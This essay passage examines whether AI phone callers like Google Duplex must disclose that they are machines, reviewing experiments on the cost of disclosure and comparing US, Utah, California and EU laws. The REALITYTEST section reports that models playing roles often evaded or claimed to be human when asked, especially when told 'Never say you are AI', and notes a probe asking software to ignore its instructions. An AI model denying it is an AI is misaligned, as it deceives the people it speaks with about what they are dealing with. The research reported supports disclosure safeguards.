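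Players cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with humans, whatever they believed about their partner. The bot was better at sustaining cooperation, but believing that a partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, which cancelled the bot's advantage. The drop was not significant in the first round, but it appeared in the second and lasted through round 50, even though the bot's behaviour gave players a reason to cooperate.

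The bot's learning algorithm made matters worse. It adjusted its strategy according to the payoff it had learned to expect, which fell further when players knew they were facing a bot. The lower the expected payoff, the less likely the algorithm was to pursue mutual cooperation.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also tried to remove the penalty without deceiving anyone. They told another 190 players that people do better if they treat the bot as if it were human. These players behaved much like those who didn't get the advice.

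### When the penalty shrinks or reverses

Two of the same researchers later worked on experiments that gave a more hopeful result for disclosure. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies with 975 people. In each round, a player with 10 points could keep them or invest them in one of two candidates. The chosen candidate received triple the amount and decided how much to return. Before choosing, the player could send both candidates a question. Some candidates were bots running GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI.

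In the first study, bots were the better choice because they returned about 19 points on average, compared with about 11 for human candidates. But when labels did not show who was a bot, players chose the two about equally often. They mistakenly attributed some of the bots' higher returns to humans and some of the humans' lower returns to bots.

Labels changed this over time. In the first two rounds of the second study, players chose labelled bots 36% of the time and humans 53%, although they did not expect the bots to return less. In the second half of the game, they chose bots 54% of the time and humans 39%. The labels let players learn which kind of partner paid better. A third, longer study found the same reversal. In that study, players without labels also came to choose bots more often than humans, but they increasingly stopped investing at all.

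Conversation may also affect how much people cooperate with an AI. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, most of them against a chatbot running GPT-5.2. Players who could not talk to the chatbot cooperated in 49% of rounds. A single chat before each game raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round added less than one percentage point. With chat before every round, people cooperated about eight points more with the AI than with another person, though this gap was not statistically significant in the last three games.

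This result shows that people who can talk to an AI partner do not always treat it worse than a human one. It does not show that conversation removed a penalty, because no group played against a human without chat. The players in Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' study could not talk to their partners, so the study's ten-point figure may have little bearing on phone calls.

The penalty still appears in some settings. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) studied 2,234 people who bargained in groups of three over how to split 12 points. Every player was human, but the screen labelled some as AI. In mixed groups, players with the AI label earned about 18% less per round than those with the human label. The gap showed little sign of fading over ten rounds.

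Some instructions said the AI players were acting on behalf of a person, as Duplex does. This barely narrowed the gap, which was £0.148 per round, compared with £0.160 for AI players described as independent. People who send a machine to negotiate for them may therefore lose out, because others may offer the machine worse terms.

The result probably differs from Jiang and colleagues' because of what players could learn from experience. Jiang and colleagues' bots were more generous than the human candidates, so experience gave players a reason to prefer them. In the bargaining game, the "AI" players were people following the same rules as everyone else, and they did nothing that rewarded a player for dropping the prejudice. Experience with AI callers may therefore reduce the negative effects of disclosure only if the calls go well.

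### What a restaurant would lose by hanging up

None of these experiments involved booking a table. The closest evidence is that Duplex still completed most of its automated calls after Google added the announcement, but Google has not published a comparison with calls without it.

A restaurant has more reason to stay on the line than a person who answers a sales call, because hanging up could lose it a booking. A sale also depends on whether the customer trusts the caller's advice, and customers in Luo and colleagues' study rated the machine as less knowledgeable and less empathetic. A person taking a booking needs little of either quality from the caller. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can profit by betraying the partner, but a restaurant gains nothing by accepting a booking and then not honouring it.

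AI callers may struggle with calls that ask for something costly, whether or not they disclose that they are machines. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that AI callers were substantially less effective than people at getting borrowers to repay overdue loans. A year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had still repaid slightly less. The study compared AI callers with people, so disclosure need not explain the gap.

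The effect of disclosure also depends on what the listener already knows. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults chat with a bot that argued for a policy. The bot moved their opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent AI label, which was practically the same. At least 98% of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI, so the label gave them almost no new information. A third group also saw the bot's instructions, including to persuade them and to hide that aim, and their opinions moved by only 6.3 points.

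Someone who answers the phone to a humanlike voice is in the opposite position. They know the purpose of a booking call from its first sentence, but they don't know that the caller is a machine. Disclosure should therefore have a larger effect on the phone than it had in the chat window, at least until restaurants expect automated calls.

The truck drivers are the best comparison, since they also received an unexpected call about routine business. A restaurant probably has more to lose by hanging up than a driver with other loads to choose from. The harm from disclosure in a booking call is therefore likely to be well below what Luo and colleagues found, and perhaps below the 11-point drop among the drivers. But even a few lost calls matter to a user who cannot phone for themselves.

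### When the listener has to ask

The listener may miss an announcement at the start of a call, or the business may leave it out. In *Disclosure by Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) proposed a second safeguard: an AI model should say that it is an AI whenever someone directly asks. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems.

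They wanted developers to build this behaviour into the model through training or a filter that a business using the model could not easily remove. On-screen labels depend on that business and do not work on a phone call. Watermarks require special tools and cannot reliably identify a caller during a conversation. Asking a question requires no equipment, and the answer does not interrupt people who have chosen to role-play with an AI.

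The proposal distinguishes what a system is from the role it plays. A model playing a character could say yes to "Are you my girlfriend?" but would have to disclose that it is an AI when asked "Are you a human?" Gausen and colleagues did not intend the proposal to replace other forms of disclosure. In their tests, models often disclosed that they were AI under ordinary instructions, much less often when playing a role, and almost never under some instructions that forbade it.

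The institute then studied what people ask when they are unsure whether they are dealing with a human or an AI. *REALITYTEST* (2026) began with a survey of 503 people in the UK, 62.6% of whom had been unsure at some point. Most of their examples came from customer service. Researchers then gave 784 people in 49 countries a set of imagined conversations and asked what they would say next to find out which it was. The participants typed or spoke 3,152 responses in five languages.

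Only 31% of the responses were direct questions, such as "Are you human or an AI chatbot?" Another 18% were questions about the other party's life, such as whether they were married, and 11% were tests, such as a request for a video call. About 3% were attempts to trick the software, for example by telling it to ignore its instructions and provide a pancake recipe. The remaining 37% contained no explicit attempt to find out. Some of the participants who gave these responses had misunderstood the task, but others looked for different evidence or ended the conversation.

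These participants knew that the other party might be a machine, and the researchers had asked them to find out. People on an ordinary call would probably ask less often. Asking can also be awkward, since the other party may be human. In imagined dating conversations, participants asked directly less often, probably to avoid offending a real match.

The researchers next put the direct questions to 17 text models and 6 speech models, each playing a role such as a bank's customer service agent. The role instructions did not mention disclosure. Text models disclosed between 8% and 92% of the time, and speech models between 10% and 57%. In the other replies, the models evaded the question or claimed to be human. Google's models were among the least likely to disclose in both groups, while Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate among text models.

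Google's low disclosure rates show that a business cannot assume a general-purpose model will say it is an AI unless instructed to. Google's phone service might still disclose when asked, because the company had built Duplex to do so in 2018 and can give a model specific instructions for its calls.

The wording of the question affected disclosure more than the choice of model did, accounting for 26% of the variation in text and 37% in speech, compared with 18% and 10% for the model. A developer could therefore test a model on a few standard questions, get good results, and still release a caller that often fails to disclose that it is an AI when a real waiter asks. Models also disclosed less in scenarios involving scams and other deception, where people were least likely to ask directly.

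Honest answers to direct questions give listeners little protection on their own. If 31% of listeners ask directly and the caller uses the speech model that most often admits to being a machine (57% of the time), roughly 18% of listeners will learn that it is one (0.31 × 0.57 ≈ 0.18). The true figure could be higher, because people can ask again and an indirect question may also get an honest answer, or lower, because many listeners will never become suspicious.

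Unreliable answers are also a problem for people who do ask. Suppose a listener thinks a caller is equally likely to be a person or a machine, and people always say they are human. If machines disclose 57% of the time when asked, a caller who does not disclose has about a 30% chance of being a machine (0.43 ÷ 1.43). If machines disclose only 5% of the time, that chance is about 49%, and the listener has learned almost nothing by asking.

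A business can create the second situation with one sentence. When the researchers added the instruction "Never say you are AI" to the three best models of each type, disclosure fell to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6, which had disclosed nearly 90% of the time when it had no role to play, fell below 5%.

A law that requires disclosure only on request would therefore not help people who never ask. It would also fail many who do ask, unless it stopped businesses from giving such instructions. Disclosure on request is more useful as a backup to an opening announcement, for a waiter who missed it or wants to check it.

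## What the law requires a machine to say

Most of today's disclosure rules are newer than the salon call, so Google did not break them when Duplex didn't say it was a machine. The call is still a good way to test the rules. This section considers whether Duplex would have to say so if it made the same call today to a salon in each jurisdiction.

What a machine must say depends on which machines and channels a law covers, whom it protects, and what exemptions it makes. It also depends on whether the law applies only to people who mean to mislead, and whether the machine must disclose at once or only when asked. The salon call was an outbound call from a consumer's assistant to a worker. Most legislators had the opposite situation in mind, in which a company's machine talks to a customer.

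| Rule | Whom it protects | When the machine must disclose | Would it cover the salon call? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1001 (2018) | People whom an online bot deceives over a sale or a vote | No set moment; disclosure is a defence | No, a phone call is not "online" |
| Utah's 2024 act, since repealed | Anyone talking to an AI in a consumer protection matter | On request | No, the receptionist did not ask |
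| Utah's 2025 act | Individuals dealing with a supplier's AI | On a clear request | No, for the same reason |
| US ruling on AI voices (2024) | People with home lines or mobile phones | Never; it concerns consent | No |
| US proposal on AI calls (2024) | People who receive AI calls | At the start | Probably, but it is only a proposal |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Anyone who deals directly with an AI | By the first interaction, unless obvious | Yes |
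| California's AB 1609 (from 2027) | Customers of large companies | When a reasonable person would probably be misled | No, the receptionist was not a customer |

California and several other states generally require everyone on a confidential phone call to consent to its recording, so companies announce the recording at the start and treat people who stay on the line as having consented. Google recorded Duplex's calls, so it had a legal reason to open with a recording notice before any of these laws required it to disclose that the caller was a machine.

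### Online accounts and phone calls

Senator Robert Hertzberg introduced SB 1001 on 5 February 2018, according to Plural Policy's *SB 1001* (2018). That was three months before Google's keynote, though the bill is sometimes taken for a response to Duplex. He was aiming at social media. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001* (2018), an analysis for a hearing on 24 April, discussed fake followers and election propaganda and did not mention phone calls.

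Even so, the bill's early definition of a bot described Duplex well. It covered any machine or program "designed to mimic or behave like a natural person" so closely that a reasonable person could not tell the difference. A spoken disclosure had to come at the beginning of the communication. Opponents, including the state's Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups, complained that the definition might catch technology the bill was not aimed at. Two weeks before the public first heard Duplex, Hertzberg agreed to drop that wording, which fitted Duplex best, and redefine a bot as a kind of online account.

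The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) defines a bot as "an automated online account" that operates with little or no human involvement. "Online" means appearing on a public-facing website, web application or digital application. A call to a salon's telephone does not fit this definition. A lawyer might argue that the Google Assistant is a digital application, but the receptionist dealt with it by phone and never used the app.

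Even if a court accepted that argument, the case would probably fail. The law forbids using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity only if the purpose is to knowingly deceive them "about the content of the communication" in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. The salon call concerned a sale, and Google probably intended the receptionist to think the caller was a person, but the content was true, assuming someone wanted the haircut. On the most natural reading, the law does not cover a call that is misleading only about whether the caller is a machine.

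The state would also have to prove that Google intended to mislead. The April amendments would have presumed this intent whenever a bot failed to disclose that it was a bot, but the California Legislature left that presumption out of the final law. The law still gives a defence to anyone who clearly discloses the bot. The law firm Perkins Coie (2019) noted that individuals cannot sue under the act, but the state's attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation.

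In *Siri, Who Are You* (2018), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine predicted that the act might prompt wider proposals to cover cases where people cannot tell whether they are talking to an AI, and gave Duplex as its example. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have rewritten the act's definitions and central prohibition, but it stalled in committee that August.

### A duty that begins with a question

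Utah's first AI disclosure law covered phone calls. Utah Code's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2024), in effect from 1 May 2024, applied to systems that learn from data, interact with a person by text, audio or visual communication, and produce unscripted replies with little or no human oversight. Duplex probably qualified, at least on calls that no operator supervised. Anyone who used such a system in a matter under the state's consumer protection laws had to disclose it only "if asked or prompted by the person", whatever their intentions.

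Under those laws, Duplex would not have had to disclose that it was a machine, because the receptionist in the recording never asked. If she had asked, it would have had to tell her, provided that the laws covered booking a haircut.

The act was stricter with licensed occupations, whose members had to disclose their use of AI at the start of a spoken exchange. Hairdressers need a licence in Utah, so a salon might have had to announce an AI that dealt with clients, although a client's AI phoning the same salon did not have to announce itself.

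In May 2025 Utah replaced this section with a narrower one. Under Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the person must make "a clear and unambiguous request" to find out whether they are dealing with a human. In the UK AI Security Institute's study, fewer than a third of responses to a suspicious conversation were direct questions, so most of the ways people probe a caller might not trigger the duty to disclose. Licensed professionals now have to disclose an AI upfront only in high-risk interactions, such as collecting health data or giving legal advice.

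Companies in Utah still have a reason to disclose at once. Each violation can cost a company up to $2,500, but the state cannot take action if the company's AI clearly identifies itself at the start and throughout the interaction. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check* reports that Utah has extended the legislation to July 2027.

### Customers and the people who serve them

Before the 2025 rewrite, Utah's duty applied to anyone who caused an AI to interact with another person. It now applies to a "supplier" that uses AI in a consumer transaction, if the system is designed to simulate conversation "with a consumer".

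Utah Code's *Definitions* (2025) describes a supplier as a seller, broker or other person who regularly solicits or engages in consumer transactions. In the salon call, the obvious supplier was the salon, and the consumer was whoever wanted the haircut. Google might count as a broker. But the receptionist was at work and not buying anything, so Duplex probably would not now be obliged to answer even if she asked it directly.

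California's newest law would not help her either. The governor signed it on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), which reproduces the act, shows that it applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue nationally. These businesses may not represent a customer service chatbot as human. If a reasonable person would probably be misled, they must also disclose that the chatbot is artificial, in the medium it uses, so a chatbot on the phone would have to say so aloud. This duty applies even if the customer does not ask, and prosecutors do not have to prove intent.

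Google is easily large enough to be covered by the act. But the act defines a customer service chatbot as one used to serve existing or prospective customers, and Duplex was being used to get service from the receptionist. A salon chain with enough revenue would have to tell Californians who called that a humanlike AI was answering the phone, but the chain's human receptionists would have no right to know that a caller was a machine.

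AB 1609 has several exemptions, including one for hospitals that covers appointment scheduling. Another covers lines that a business reserves for its employees or for other businesses, so it would not apply to a salon's public number. A first violation can cost up to $5,000 and each later one up to $10,000. Only public prosecutors can bring a case. Customers can also ask for a human, which gives disclosure a practical use. The company must then make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or book them a call within one business day.

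There is a decent case for protecting customers first. Luo and colleagues' undisclosed chatbot sold as well as proficient workers, so a company can make money when customers mistake a machine for a person. The receptionist in Google's recording, by contrast, lost little. But that difference does not explain why a worker who directly asks a caller whether it is a machine should have no right to an answer.

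### Consent to an artificial voice

US federal law regulates artificial voices mainly by requiring consent. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". On 8 February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the phone network, ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices count as artificial under the Act. The FCC's news release (2024) presented the ruling as a new tool against voice-cloning scams. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024) adds that the restrictions apply even when a live agent controls the voice.

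Whether the ruling covers a call to the salon depends on the kind of phone line the salon uses. According to Orrick's *FCC ruling determines AI calls are subject to TCPA regulations* (2024), the act requires prior consent for artificial-voice calls to home lines, with some exceptions, and for non-emergency calls to mobile numbers. An ordinary business landline seems to fall outside both categories. Google would need consent to call a hairdresser who takes bookings on a mobile, though it could argue that she gave it by advertising the number for bookings. District courts may also reject the FCC's reading of the act, since the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025) that they need not follow it.

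None of this would have required Duplex to say that it was a machine. FCC rules require artificial-voice callers to identify the person or company behind the call at the start. But the FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) acknowledged that the rules don't require callers to disclose the technology they use. A caller that said only "I'm calling from Google" would probably comply.

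In the same document, the FCC proposed to close this gap. Anyone using an AI-generated voice on an outbound call would have to disclose it clearly at the start, even if they didn't mean to mislead and no one asked. The salon call fits this description well, although the FCC was writing about calls to consumers and might have excluded business landlines. The FCC also asked whether AI calls should carry a special tone, like the audible marker that Walsh's argument suggests. It proposed to exempt people with speech or hearing disabilities from the act's consent and identification requirements when they use an artificial voice to make calls. A deaf customer who used Duplex to book a haircut might have qualified.

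The FCC adopted the proposal for public comment in August 2024. It does not appear to have either enacted or withdrawn it since.

The FCC's latest dispute over AI voices is again about consent. On 31 August 2026, Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, asked the FCC to let callers make noncommercial political calls to mobile phones in an artificial voice without prior consent (FCC, *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver*, 2026). Callers could phone three times in 30 days and would have ten days to honour a request to stop. In *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, Rouzer (2026) objected that these limits would do little because so many political groups could each make their own calls.

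Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democratic commissioner, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation" in ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). In October an FCC spokesperson said the agency had no plans to move the petition towards an order, according to EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026). The petition would not affect a commercial call like the salon's, and it is not about disclosure. Louisiana, Tennessee and Vermont passed their own laws in 2026 requiring disclosure for certain AI-generated campaign communications.

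### What is obvious to the listener

The European Union's AI Act contains the broadest of these duties. Article 50(1), which has applied since 2 August 2026, covers AI systems intended to interact directly with people. The provider must design such a system so that people clearly learn they are dealing with an AI, no later than the first interaction. The duty is not limited to online accounts or customers, and it applies regardless of intent and whether or not anyone asks. If Duplex phoned a salon in the EU today, Google would have to make it identify itself as an AI.

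The main exception applies when it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person, given the circumstances, that they are dealing with an AI. A flat, mechanical voice might meet that test, but the voice in the salon call would not, since Google played the recording to show how human it sounded. The "um" and "mm-hmm" make the exception less likely to apply. Another exception covers some systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime, but it does not apply to booking appointments.

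As long as people also phone restaurants, a waiter can't identify a machine just by knowing that many callers are machines. Google would therefore have a weak case if it one day argued that waiters are so used to automated bookings that a machine is obvious however it sounds.

It is less clear when the machine must identify itself. In June 2018 Duplex did so just after making its request. That would probably be early enough, because it was still the caller's first turn and the other person had not yet had to answer anything. A company that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

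There is no well-known case of a regulator punishing anyone under SB 1001, Utah's acts or Article 50(1) because an AI caller failed to identify itself. Article 50(1) has applied only since August 2026, but SB 1001 has been in force since July 2019. One reason may be that people who never learn the caller was a machine have nothing to report. Unlawful robocalls are easier to notice. According to ABC News, two men were fined about $5.1 million over calls in 2020 that falsely warned voters that voting by mail could lead to arrest.

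### Free speech and anonymity

In the United States, the main objection to compulsory disclosure rests on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech and protects anonymous speech. Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo set out this objection in *Regulating Bot Speech*, a 2019 law review article. A bot often carries the words of its maker, and a compulsory label can change what those words express, as when the bot is art or satire. Enforcement is also a problem, because people accused of being bots may have to prove that they are human and may lose their anonymity in doing so.

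The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made a similar complaint about early versions of SB 1001, fearing that platforms would mistakenly label real people as bots or delete their accounts. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the bill would have required large platforms to investigate users' reports of bots within 72 hours and decide whether to label or remove the accounts. The final law has no such requirement, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thought legislators had narrowed the bill to avoid a constitutional challenge.

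Political consultants raised free speech objections again when the FCC proposed its rule for AI calls. Their trade association, the AAPC (2024), called the proposal "overly broad and arbitrary" and said it would not address the real problem of deceptive calls.

These objections are strong when an anonymous person posts about politics but much weaker when a machine calls a salon. Saying "I'm an automated service" does not reveal who wants the haircut, and Google knows which of its callers are machines, so no one has to prove they are human. American courts also allow governments to require plain factual statements in commercial speech if these help prevent deception and are not unduly burdensome. The Supreme Court set out that rule for advertising in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). The rule may not extend to a booking call made for a consumer, but its reasoning fits. Lamo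 and Calo themselves were more receptive to rules for particular settings than to one rule for every bot.

Swindlers will ignore a duty to disclose, as the consultants say, but a regulator who caught one would only have to show that the AI caller didn't identify itself as an AI. Under SB 1001, the state must prove what the bot's user intended. California protected anonymous speakers by limiting that law to online accounts, but this also excluded phone calls. A disclosure rule for AI voices on outbound commercial calls would protect the receptionist who answers without affecting anonymous speakers.
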